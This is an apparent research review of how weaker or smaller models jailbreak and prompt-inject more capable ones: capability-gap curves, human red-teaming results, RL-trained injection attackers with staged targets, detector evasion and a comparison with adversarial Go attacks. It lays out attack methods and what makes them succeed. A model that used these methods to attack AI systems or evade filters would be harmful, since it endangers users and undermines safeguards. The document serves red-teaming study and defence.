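An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can learn to exploit the judge's errors, a problem called reward hacking. Li and colleagues saw some cases. In early experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker for a single goal, with a fixed detector as the judge. It produced simpler attacks and more reward hacking than their later attackers, which trained on many goals with written criteria. Li and colleagues expect the problem to be smaller in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

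## Do attacks fail once the target is more capable than the attacker?

An ordinary model that is only prompted to attack usually succeeds less often as its target becomes more capable, but it can still succeed against a target somewhat more capable than itself. How much more capable the target must be before the attacks fail depends largely on the target's safety training and on how many attempts the attacker gets.

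Panfilov and colleagues ran the largest study of this question, with 29 targets and more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They used four attack methods, including PAIR, tree search and Crescendo. In Crescendo, the attacker starts with a harmless conversation, escalates gradually, and withdraws any message the target refuses. Each attacker made up to 25 attempts at each of the same 50 harmful requests, and the researchers kept the best method's result for each pair.

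An attempt counted as a failure if the attacker didn't write its prompt in the required format, so some weak attackers may have scored badly without the target refusing anything.

### A formula for the capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues do not simply subtract one MMLU-Pro score from the other, because going from 0.89 to 0.99 is arguably a bigger improvement than going from 0.20 to 0.30. They first convert each score p, the share of questions answered correctly, with the logit function:

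logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

This is zero when p is 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The capability gap is then

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

which is negative when the target is the more capable model. For each target, they fitted a straight line through the results of all its attackers:

logit(ASR) = k · gap + b

Here ASR is the share of the 50 requests on which at least one attempt worked. The slope k sets how quickly success changes with the gap, and b sets the success rate when the two models have equal scores. The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back into a success rate.

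The paper gives the median fit as a slope of 1.73 and an intercept of −0.79. If −0.79 is b, an attacker as capable as its target succeeds on 31% of requests. But this conflicts with the paper's own fits for individual targets, which have a median b of about +1.2 once the outliers are removed. The figure is much closer to the median of −b/k, about −0.74, which is the gap at which half the requests succeed. The first version of the paper, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), has the same mismatch, with a median fit of 1.5 and −0.7. If −0.79 is really the halfway point, the formula should be

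logit(ASR) = 1.73 · (gap + 0.79)

The two readings give very different predictions. If an attacker scores 0.5 and a target scores 0.8, their logits are 0 and 1.39, so the gap is −1.39. The table shows the predicted success rate for this pair, for the reverse pair, and for two equal models.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | If −0.79 is b | If −0.79 is the halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
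| 0.5 | 0.8 | −1.39 | 4% | 26% |
| Equal | Equal | 0 | 31% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | +1.39 | 83% | 98% |

The last column is probably right, because it agrees with the individual fits and with the researchers' statement that an attacker is highly effective while it is at least as capable as the target. If so, the attacker that scores 0.5 still gets harmful help from the target that scores 0.8 on about a quarter of requests.

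Attacks rarely succeed when the capability gap is very large. At gaps below −3.5, roughly an attacker at 0.15 facing a target at 0.85, no attacker succeeded on more than 20% of requests.

The closed reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are the best test of weak attackers because they were more capable than every attacker in the study. Panfilov and colleagues say that a curve fitted to the open Qwen 2.5 models predicted the results for these targets well. However, the lines fitted to the reasoning models themselves fit rather loosely. The attacker's MMLU-Pro score accounts for between 29% and 47% of the variation in success rates (R²) on these targets, compared with about 80% for most of the Qwen models.

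### A better attacker gains more than a better target

When the target stays the same, the gap changes only because the attacker changes, so the slope k measures how much a more capable attacker gains. It cannot show that a more capable target is safer. Showing that requires comparing b across targets. If only the gap mattered, b would be the same for every target.

Targets vary widely in how vulnerable they are. The fits for individual targets predict that an attacker with the same score as its target would succeed on 94% of requests against the largest Qwen 2.5 model and on about 2% against the smallest Llama 2. The three Llama 2 models and the smallest Llama 3 resisted even much more capable attackers. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety training, and they exclude all four from the median because the formula fits them badly.

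Within a family of models, b also tends to rise with size. An equally capable attacker would succeed on about 39% of requests against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 82% against the 70-billion-parameter version. A single curve for all targets would therefore overstate how much the larger model's extra ability protects it. One possible reason for the rise in b is that an attacker only as capable as a small target writes poor attacks.

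Evidence from human attackers supports the same conclusion. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's attempts to break models, Davies (2025) described only a mild tendency for more capable models to resist better. The talk's published summary gives an R² of 0.097, so capability accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance.

Davies took the data from a competition the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, apparently the one described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to get 22 models to break the rules of simulated jobs, such as shopping for a customer or handling medical records. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and at least once with every model. The researchers compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science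 questions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar scores, but attacks worked substantially more often on one than on the other. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on benchmarks, but it was not correspondingly more resistant.

These results may be compatible with a steep curve, because success could depend strongly on the attacker's ability and only weakly on the target's. Panfilov and colleagues tested attackers of very different ability against each target, while in the competition one pool of people attacked many targets.

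The analyses also differ. Panfilov and colleagues gave each target its own b, which accounts for differences in safety training. The competition graph combines models from eight companies, so the same differences add scatter and lower the R². The competition also covered a narrower range of ability, which makes any effect of ability harder to see. Its 22 models were all near the frontier at the time, while the other study's targets went down to half a billion parameters.

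Davies attributes some models' improved resistance mainly to the companies' investment in safeguards, such as extra training and separate classifiers that check for harmful exchanges. Safeguards vary widely. The research organization FAR.AI attacked a set of models with one automated toolkit and found that the cost of breaking them differed more than a hundredfold (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*).

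### How to get a success rate of 97%

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak nine target models. For each of 70 harmful requests, every attacker held a ten-turn conversation with every target, planning its next message in a scratchpad the target could not see. The paper reports a success rate of 97.14% "across all model combinations".

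The 97.14% figure is the share of requests (68 of 70) for which at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairs succeeded, not how often a typical attacker beat a typical target. If every pair had an independent 10% chance of success on each request, at least one would succeed on about 98% of requests (1 − 0.9³⁶). Real pairs are not independent, but the example shows how a high overall figure can come from attackers that usually fail.

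The results for individual models vary much more. The next table gives the share of requests on which each attacker beat at least one of the nine targets. For some of the targets, it also gives the share on which that target lost to at least one of the four attackers.

| Attacker | Requests won | Target | Requests lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
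| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | GPT-4o | 61% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| | | Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

Three judge models scored each answer from 0 to 5, and Hagendorff and colleagues counted only a 5 as a success. They reserved that score for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. When they put the requests to the targets directly, even the worst-performing target reached a 5 on only about 4% of them, so the conversations did raise the success rate.

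A single request could draw up to 360 answers from the targets, with ten turns for each of the 36 attacker-target pairs. In the study by Panfilov and colleagues, a success rate covers one attacker making at most 25 attempts against one target. The two headline results are therefore compatible, and neither the 97% nor the rates in the table can be inferred from the capability-gap curve.

Hagendorff and colleagues did not rank their models by general ability, so their experiment does not directly test what happens when the attacker is weaker than the target. It does suggest that a model's ability is a poor predictor of how well it resists attacks. Llama 3.1 70B was one of the older targets, yet it resisted far better than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

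### Which abilities make a good attacker?

General ability is also an imperfect predictor of how well a model attacks. Qwen3 235B, a large reasoning model, did badly because it kept revealing its plans to the target. It also confused its role and sometimes tried to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to stop once they had obtained a harmful answer, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail. Hagendorff and colleagues used these models unmodified, so the attackers' own safety training may have weakened their attacks. Panfilov and colleagues had avoided this problem by removing refusals from their attackers.

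Panfilov and colleagues also compared attackers' average success with their scores on different parts of MMLU-Pro. The correlation was strongest for social-science questions and generally weaker for science and engineering. The researchers suggest that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion. This fits the other study, where the attacking models used flattery or tried to build rapport in about 85% of their messages and presented the request as education or research in 69%.

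However, the evidence that social skill plays a special role is modest. More capable models score higher on nearly every benchmark, so every correlation was high, and a model can know the answers to psychology exam questions without being persuasive. An experiment that changed an attacker's persuasive skill but not its other abilities would be more convincing.

An attack's success depends on its method as well as on the model that carries it out. Panfilov and colleagues found that a better method shifts the whole curve but barely changes its slope, so the attack keeps working when the attacker is further behind the target. PAIR beat Crescendo in 490 of the 573 pairs tested with both, though Crescendo did better against well-defended targets. The curve's position therefore depends on the methods available in 2025. The paper originally called these relationships scaling "laws" but changed the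 term to "trends" in a later version.

### Newer models and prompt injection

In the autumn of 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested much newer models. Their paper, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, studied prompt injection instead of jailbreaks. In each of 100 scenarios, the target was using software tools for a user, and the attacker had to make it call an unrelated tool with the right inputs. In one scenario, the attacker had to get a model that was booking a tutoring session to record someone's blood pressure.

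The researchers planted harmless actions because they wanted to test only whether a model accepted a stranger's instruction. A model that knows a lot about security may refuse a dangerous action even after it has accepted the instruction.

Each attacker consisted of 16 copies of one model, working in pairs. Each copy could test up to 20 injections, for a total of up to 320 queries, and the copies could read one another's notes and best attempts. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the target resisted the first 150 queries. Attackers are ordered from least capable on the left to most capable on the right.

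| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

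Every target did worst against the strongest attacker. Gemini 4 Argon was also the most robust target, but when another swarm of Argon agents attacked it, its resistance fell from 87% at 150 queries to 66% at the full 320.

In six of these pairs, the attacker is clearly weaker than the target by the researchers' ordering of the Gemini models. In three of the six, Flash models attacked Argon and never succeeded within 150 queries. In the other three, a Flash model attacked a newer Flash model and succeeded in 21% to 24% of scenarios.

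Being weaker hardly reduced the attackers' success in those last three pairs. Gemini 3.6 Flash broke its successor, 3.7 Flash, in 21% of scenarios, while 3.7 Flash broke a copy of itself in 18%. With only 100 scenarios, a three-point difference means little, but the results show no sign of a sharp fall in success when the target is the more capable model.

Kurakin and colleagues note that the three open models at the bottom of the table do well on standard benchmarks, but even the weakest Gemini attacker broke them in more than 90% of scenarios. On ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54%, Kimi K3 32% and DeepSeek 25%, all above Gemini 3.8 Flash's 22%. As an attacker, Flash still broke them in 93% to 97% of scenarios. Flash is the weaker model only on that one test, which covers a narrow skill, but the example shows that technical ability can give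 a target little protection.

Zero successes against Argon in 100 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and 3.8 Flash did occasionally succeed in a separate set of runs, where Argon resisted 99.1% of the time. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each broke Argon in about 3% of scenarios. The weaker attackers might have had a few more successes with the full 320 queries. The paper reports results at that limit only for the Argon attacker, which broke a copy of itself more than twice as often with the extra queries.

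Argon reasons in writing before it acts, and the main experiment hid this reasoning from the attacker. When 3.8 Flash, a weak attacker, could read the reasoning, its success rate against Argon rose from 0% to 8%.

The swarms in the table also benefited from past successes, since they started with a library of strategies that had worked against an older Gemini model. Kurakin and colleagues tested how much the library contributed by varying it while keeping Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target. The figures are the percentage of scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

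| Attacker | No library | Ready-made library | Library built during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9 | 27 | 39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65 | 66 | 95 |

The ready-made library of strategies tripled the weaker attacker's success rate but barely changed the stronger attacker's, evidently because the stronger attacker could find such strategies by itself. Both attackers improved most when they stored what they learned on one scenario and used it on the next.

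It is hard to say how much of Argon's resistance comes from its greater ability, because developers also train models specifically to ignore planted instructions and the experiment did not separate the two effects. Gemini 3.8 Flash was no more robust overall than the older 3.7 Flash, which suggests that resistance does not automatically rise as models improve. The tests ran without the external defences that Google normally places around its models, so the rates do not describe attacks on its finished products.

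### Will human testers stop finding failures?

Panfilov and colleagues used their curve to predict how well human red-teamers will do as targets become more capable. They fixed the human's MMLU-Pro score at 0.898, to represent expert performance, and raised the target's score. If the curve's halfway point is −0.79, the human succeeds on half the requests when the target scores about 0.95, but on only about 6% when it scores 0.99. They conclude that human testing will stop being effective once models surpass human ability, and that automated attackers will have to take over.

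This forecast depends on how one defines the capability gap. Panfilov and colleagues also tried the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores, which fitted their data marginally better than the logit version (average R² of 0.66 versus 0.64). By that measure, even a target with a perfect score is ahead of the human by less than a model at 0.8 is ahead of one at 0.7, so human success would hardly fall. They prefer the logit because they expect it to capture progress near the top of the scale better. That is reasonable, but they had few models near the top to check it against.

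The forecast also assumes that people attack the way these automated methods do. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people keep learning, and that someone who finds a trick that works on one request will try it on the next. The strategy library experiment suggests this learning matters a good deal, since the library raised Argon's success rate from 65% to 95%.

Some evidence suggests that human attacks are becoming less effective. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks collected from a later Gray Swan competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But people wrote those attacks for other models, and they might succeed more often if they attacked the new models directly. The low rate also fits Davies's explanation that companies' work on safeguards does more to stop attacks than the models' growing ability does.

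The formula has a more basic limit for specialist attackers because it relies on benchmark scores. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that training could make a weak model a much stronger attacker without changing the formula's prediction. They were not very worried about this in 2025, because attackers trained against one target often did poorly against newer ones.

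## Can a small model trained only to attack break a far more capable one?

A small model trained only to attack can break a far more capable one, at least in benchmark tests. Before training, the same small model almost never succeeds against such targets, so its success comes from the training, not its general ability. The hard part is starting the training, because an attacker that always fails has nothing to learn from.

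### Small attackers in 2025

In September 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues at the research organization Transluce reported training small open-weight models (models anyone can download) to write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals. On 48 high-risk tasks, these attackers succeeded 78% of the time against GPT-5-main, 92% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 90% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading commercial models at the time. These rates depend on the number of attempts and on how success is judged, and with only 48 tasks the difference between 90% and 92% means little.

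A similar result for prompt injection came a month later. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) used a method they called RL-Hammer to train Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to attack models that use software tools. In InjecAgent, the benchmark they used, the attacker's text appears in a tool's output, and the attack succeeds if the target then takes the intended action. A program checks the action and its inputs, so the results do not depend on a judge model.

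The table shows the success rate on 100 test cases before and after training. The researchers trained a separate attacker for each target.

| Target | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 83% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 77% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning reached a success rate of about 60% against an undefended Llama model but stayed near zero against hardened ones, even after long training. Training on the easy model first did not help, because the attacker became too specialized in beating it. Partway through that training, however, the attacker occasionally found something that also worked on a hardened model. Wen and colleagues therefore trained it against an easy target and a hard one at the same time, with partial credit for breaking only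 one.

Most of these attackers were of little use against newer models. The one that broke GPT-4o in 98% of cases broke GPT-5 in 1%, and the one trained against GPT-5-mini never broke GPT-5. One exception was the GPT-4o attacker's 56% success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Still, a developer in 2025 could reasonably hope that each new model would force attackers to start again.

### When every attempt fails

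RL-Hammer stopped working on later models. In 2026, Yin and colleagues used it to train an attacker against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, which OpenAI had hardened with its own attacking model, GPT-Red. The attacker scored zero against both.

They also tried a stronger method, a form of reinforcement learning that Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) had designed in *PISmith* for targets that an attacker rarely beats. It keeps the attempts varied while successes are scarce and gives the few successes extra weight. *PISmith* tested it on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, with the open model Qwen3-4B as the attacker. After training on 100 examples from a single dataset, the attacker succeeded on 87% of single attempts, averaged over 13 benchmarks. An attacker trained with RL-Hammer succeeded on 48%. Without training, Qwen3-4B succeeded on 16% using PAIR and 11% using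 the tree-search method.

Against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, PISmith scored zero too. Extra weight on successes makes no difference when there are none.

Both methods compare a group of K attempts at the same case, so the attacker learns nothing from a group in which all of them fail or all succeed. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability s. The chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

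1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

where (1 − s)^K is the chance that every attempt fails and s^K the chance that every attempt succeeds. The next table gives the result for groups of 16.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Share of groups the attacker can learn from |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1.6% |

An attacker that succeeds once in a thousand attempts wastes almost all of its training, while one that succeeds once in twenty can learn from more than half of its groups. If the target is so easy that the attacker nearly always wins, the attacker also learns almost nothing, as the last row shows.

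One way around the problem is to change the reward. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramer, 2026) notes that a prompt injection must make the target call a particular tool with the right inputs, which random attempts almost never achieve. Its method scores attempts by comparison, so it does not have to wait for one to succeed. The paper reports a 21.88% success rate against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, where fixed-template attacks failed completely.

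### Choosing the intermediate targets

Yin and colleagues kept the all-or-nothing reward and changed the targets. They used PISmith to train Qwen3-4B against an easier model, then continued training it against a harder one. The Go researchers had done something similar with KataGo, but they could use a long series of versions of one program. Yin and colleagues used separate commercial models, and it was not obvious which ones would prepare the attacker for harder ones.

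The benchmark was AgentDyn. In its 560 test cases, a model uses tools for shopping, for daily life or on the software-hosting site GitHub. The table shows the results for each sequence of training targets.

| Trained against, in order | Tested against | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
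| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna, GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna, GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

Replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-4o-mini as the attacker's first training target cut the final success rate against Luna from 87.5% to 1.4%. Both are weaker targets than Luna. The attacker learned to beat GPT-4o-mini very well, but what it learned rarely worked against Luna, so the second stage began with almost no successes. Leaving Luna out of the training sequence for Terra similarly cut the success rate against Terra from 45.0% to 1.6%.

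Yin and colleagues compare the attacks that four of their attackers wrote for one test case, and the differences suggest why GPT-4o-mini was a poor model to train against. The attacker trained on it openly contradicted the user's request. Developers train robust models to reject such contradictions, but GPT-4o-mini accepted them, so training on this easy target could reinforce a habit that fails against other models. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano no longer contradicted the user, and the later attackers also avoided contradiction and became less insistent. One example is only weak evidence, but it fits the scores.

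The researchers could predict which steps would work by testing the attacker on the next target before training against it. They gave each candidate attacker ten attempts at each of the 180 GitHub cases. The one that had trained only on GPT-5-nano failed against Terra in all 1,800 attempts. The one that had then trained against Luna succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, a very low rate for an attack but enough for it to start learning.

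At the start of training, the attacker's successes clustered in the easier cases, as they did in the final results against Terra, so it had successes to learn from in only about 11 of the 180 cases (6.1%). After training against Terra, it broke 105 of those 180 cases.

### Models the attacker had never trained against

The trained attacker also worked on models that were not used in its training, which RL-Hammer's attackers had done only inconsistently. The table shows the new attacker's results on AgentDyn without further training.

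| New target | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.9% | 7.3% |

The second model in the table had been trained with SecOPD to resist attackers that adapt to a defence. The attacker did slightly better against GPT-6-Luna than against Terra, the last model it trained against, even though GPT-6-Luna belongs to a newer generation than any of its training targets. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored zero against five of the first six models and broke Muse-Spark-1.2, a Meta model, in one of 560 cases.

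Once an attacker succeeds some of the time, it can keep improving without a new series of intermediate targets. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker further against Muse-Spark-1.2, and its ASR@10 rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. Meta then released Muse-Spark-1.3, which it described as more resistant to prompt injection. The attacker trained against the old version still broke the new one in 73.9% of cases.

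This weakens but does not remove the hope that a new model makes old attackers obsolete. The rates vary from 7% to 95%, and Yin and colleagues do not isolate what makes a target easy for an attacker trained on a different one. Their attacker was trained on three targets in succession and on a different benchmark from RL-Hammer's, so the better transfer could come from the sequence of targets, from PISmith or from the training cases.

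### The effect on the capability-gap curve

Because the capability-gap curve relies on benchmark scores, it gives roughly the same prediction for Qwen3-4B before and after attack training. The actual results against GPT-6-Luna were 0% before training and 47.3% after.

A rough calculation shows how large the error is. Against Muse-Spark-1.2, training raised the success rate from one case in 560 to 35.5%. At the curve's median slope of 1.73, an ordinary attacker would need about 3.3 more units of capability to improve that much, which is like going from 16% to 84% on MMLU-Pro. The slope comes from jailbreaks, not prompt injections, so the figure is only an illustration. Still, it suggests that training can help an attacker as much as moving from a very weak model to a strong one.

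Benchmark scores also don't reflect whether the target was trained to resist attacks. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained attackers that broke five undefended open reasoning models nearly 100% of the time. They then trained the same models to process a disguised harmful request, or a text with a planted instruction (prompt injection), the same way as the plain version. New attackers did much worse against most of the defended models, even though those models' scores on a general knowledge test had changed little. However, the defence barely protected one of the five against prompt injection.

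The curve may still hold for ordinary models prompted to attack, which is what it measured, but it doesn't justify assuming that a model is safe from every less capable one. The target's ability may still matter too. Yin and colleagues' attacker did best against Luna, worse against Terra and worst against Sol, which they describe as the most robust GPT-5.6 model. That pattern could reflect greater ability, better defensive training or both, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

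### How far the results reach

The largest gap in the evidence is GPT-5.6-Sol, which Yin and colleagues could not afford to train against because it costs considerably more to query than Terra. The 7.3% comes from an attacker trained against other models, so it is a lower bound on what an attacker trained against Sol could achieve. On the GitHub cases, the attacker broke Sol 16.7% of the time, while training against Terra started from 6.1%. By the researchers' own test, Sol's rate is high enough for training to begin, but how much the attacker would improve is unknown.

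The overall rates also include all 180 GitHub cases, nearly a third of the benchmark. The attacker trained on these cases and generally did best on them. Without them, its ASR@10, calculated from the published figures, falls from 45.0% to about 39% against Terra and from 47.3% to about 32% against GPT-6-Luna, but hardly changes against GPT-5.6-Luna.

A second benchmark, AgentDojo, is a stricter test because none of its 629 cases appeared in training. The attacker trained through to Terra reached an ASR@10 of 29.9% against Terra. Its success rate ranged from 17.7% on office tasks to 91.4% on messaging tasks in Slack. An attacker whose training stopped at Luna broke Luna in 72.5% of cases.

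In both benchmarks, the attacker received the user's exact request and a description of where its text would appear for each case, information that a real attacker would often lack. Someone who plants an instruction on a public web page usually has to guess what the visitor's AI system is doing. RL-Hammer's attackers received only the goal of the attack, and some settled on fixed wording that they could put around almost any goal. An attacker therefore doesn't always need to know the user's request, but Yin and colleagues do not report how theirs would do without it.

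An attack's goal may also affect whether it succeeds. In the case the researchers examined closely, the goal was only to post a compliment about a software project. A model that follows such an instruction might still refuse one that would obviously hurt the user.

Giving the target more time to think made little difference. Yin and colleagues ran their main tests with GPT-5.6 at its middle setting for reasoning effort, then repeated the Terra test at low and high effort without retraining the attacker. The ASR@10 fell from 48.4% at low effort to 45.0% at the middle setting and 43.6% at high effort, so the extra reasoning prevented a successful attack in only about one case in twenty.

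All these tests took place in simulated environments, through the interfaces developers use to build on the models. A finished product can have further protection, such as a separate program that screens incoming text or a rule that the user must approve certain actions. Some attacks that worked on the model alone would presumably fail against such a product.

Publicly available filters, however, have a poor record against trained attackers. Wen and colleagues tested RL-Hammer against four detectors. Its attacks got past three without being trained to do so, and past all four once training rewarded evasion. Yin and colleagues tested PISmith against seven defences added to a small open model. Some screened the text for planted instructions, and others tried to make those instructions harmless. The defences that stopped more attacks made the model much worse at its ordinary work, while those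 that let it work well were easy to break. The private systems that AI companies use may be better, but neither study tested them.

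## In what sense are these attackers weaker, and are the Go and language-model cases alike?

The attackers that beat KataGo and the leading language models have less general skill than their targets and are usually smaller, but they are not weaker at the one task they trained for, and some used a great deal of computing power. The table compares four attackers. The prompted model represents those that Panfilov and colleagues tested against more capable targets, and the human expert is Kellin Pelrine, who learned to beat KataGo from the cyclic attacker's games.

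| Attacker | General skill | Size | Training compute relative to the target's | Queries to the target | Access | Who decides success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic Go attacker | About 17 kyu, a novice's level | Needs 1/48 of KataGo's computation per position | 14% (10% by a later estimate) | About 1 million training games, plus constant use of KataGo's network | Gray-box | The rules of Go |
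| Prompted weaker model | At most about 0.62 on MMLU-Pro, below the target | Varies; sizes of closed targets unpublished | None for attacking; about 1,500 examples to remove refusals | Up to 25 attempts per request with each method | Black-box | A separate judge model |
| Trained four-billion-parameter model | Unpublished after training | 4 billion parameters; target's size unpublished | Unpublished | Ten per test case; training total unpublished | Black-box, but told the user's request | The benchmark's check that the target did the planted task |
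| Human expert | Strong amateur, far below KataGo | Not applicable | None of his own | 15 games in the main test; practice total unpublished | Ordinary play | The rules of Go |

The 14% figure makes the cyclic attacker's training look smaller than it was. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for 2,223 GPU-days, more than four times the 513 that the original version of KataGo needed to overtake the superhuman program ELF OpenGo. Much of the attacker's compute went to running KataGo's search, though. The attacker still plays like a novice because its training rewarded it only for beating KataGo.

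The attacker also relies on the target's strength during play. Its own network is small, but it runs KataGo's much larger network to predict the replies to its moves. Over a million training games, with perhaps a hundred of its own moves per game and 600 search steps per move, it may have run KataGo's network tens of billions of times. More accurate predictions can greatly raise the win rate. Against KataGo at 8 visits, the earlier passing attacker won 15% of games when it assumed that KataGo would reply without searching, and 88% when it ran KataGo's actual search to predict the replies.

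The language-model attackers had only black-box access and no comparable advantage, so the four-billion-parameter model is a weaker attacker in a stricter sense than the Go program.

### Advantages that make up for the weakness

Five advantages help to offset an attacker's lack of general skill. They usually occur together, but a few results come close to isolating them.

An attacker that trains after its target has finished training can prepare against it. In the nine rounds of attack and defence that Tseng and colleagues ran, the side that had trained last usually won, although neither side's skill at Go changed much between rounds.

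Being trained after the attacker helps a defender less if the defender has not seen the attack. The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained against Muse-Spark-1.2 still broke that model's supposedly more resistant successor in most cases.

Studying one fixed opponent also matters. For much of its training, the passing attacker won more than 90% of games against both KataGo's newest network and one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. As the attacker kept training against the newest network, its win rate against the older one fell to about 22%, even though the older network is weaker. Much of what the attacker was learning by then evidently worked only against the newest network.

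An attacker that needs only one success gains proportionally more from repeated attempts when each attempt rarely succeeds. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained a model to jailbreak other AI agents and tested it on very hard tasks it had not seen before. The best attacker that used only prompting succeeded on 1.7% of single attempts and on 15.0% of tasks when given ten attempts, close to the 16% expected if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.983¹⁰). The trained attacker succeeded on 67.0% of single attempts but on only 80.4% of tasks when given ten, because its remaining failures were concentrated in tasks where every attempt failed.

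The cyclic attacker's progress against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits shows the value of practice most clearly. It won 64.6% of games after about 750 GPU-days of training, 94% after 1,206 and 95.7% after 2,223. Anyone with a copy of KataGo can practise like this for as long as they can pay for the computing. Practising against a commercial language model requires the company's permission and costs money for every query. The price of queries stopped Yin and colleagues from training against GPT-5.6-Sol.

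An attacker needs some signal of success to learn from practice. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, the four-billion-parameter attacker learned almost nothing when it started with no successes, but it did learn when it started with a success rate of 1.9%. The version that learned had also trained against an extra model beforehand, so the starting success rate may not explain the whole difference. In Go, the attacker gets more signal because it learns something even from the games it loses.

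Pelrine had few of these advantages, but he could learn from an attacker that had them. Once a search has found a weakness that people can understand, someone else can exploit it with far fewer resources. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could develop an attack on an open system and then try it on a closed one.

### Does the test for non-transitivity carry over?

In Go, the attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. This cycle is the evidence that the attacker exploits a flaw in KataGo. By this test, an attacker is a true specialist if it beats the target but loses to something the target beats.

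The test works in Go because both players have the same task and win in the same way. In a jailbreak, one model tries to get harmful help and the other can only refuse or comply. A target that refuses has survived the attack, but it hasn't beaten the attacker at anything. It is also unclear what it would mean for the target to "beat" some other model, as the second step of the cycle requires.

One could make the contest symmetric by letting each model play both roles. *The Token Games* (2026) does something similar with reasoning, in duels where language models set puzzles for each other. The results give each model a rating E, and the probability that model A beats model B is

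P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

A rating of this kind cannot represent a cycle. If A is rated 200 points above B, and B 200 above C, the formula gives A a 76% chance of beating B, B a 76% chance of beating C, and A a 91% chance of beating C. If C beat A most of the time, no set of ratings could fit all three results. *The Token Games* also notes that a model's ability to solve hard puzzles need not match its ability to set them, and a single rating hides that difference.

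A two-way jailbreaking match would have the same problem. The four-billion-parameter attacker breaks Terra in 45% of test cases. Suppose that Terra attacked the small model and broke it in 90%. Terra would win the match easily and there would be no cycle, even though the small model's attack would be just as effective. The result would mostly reflect how poorly the small model defends itself, which is irrelevant to whether it can attack.

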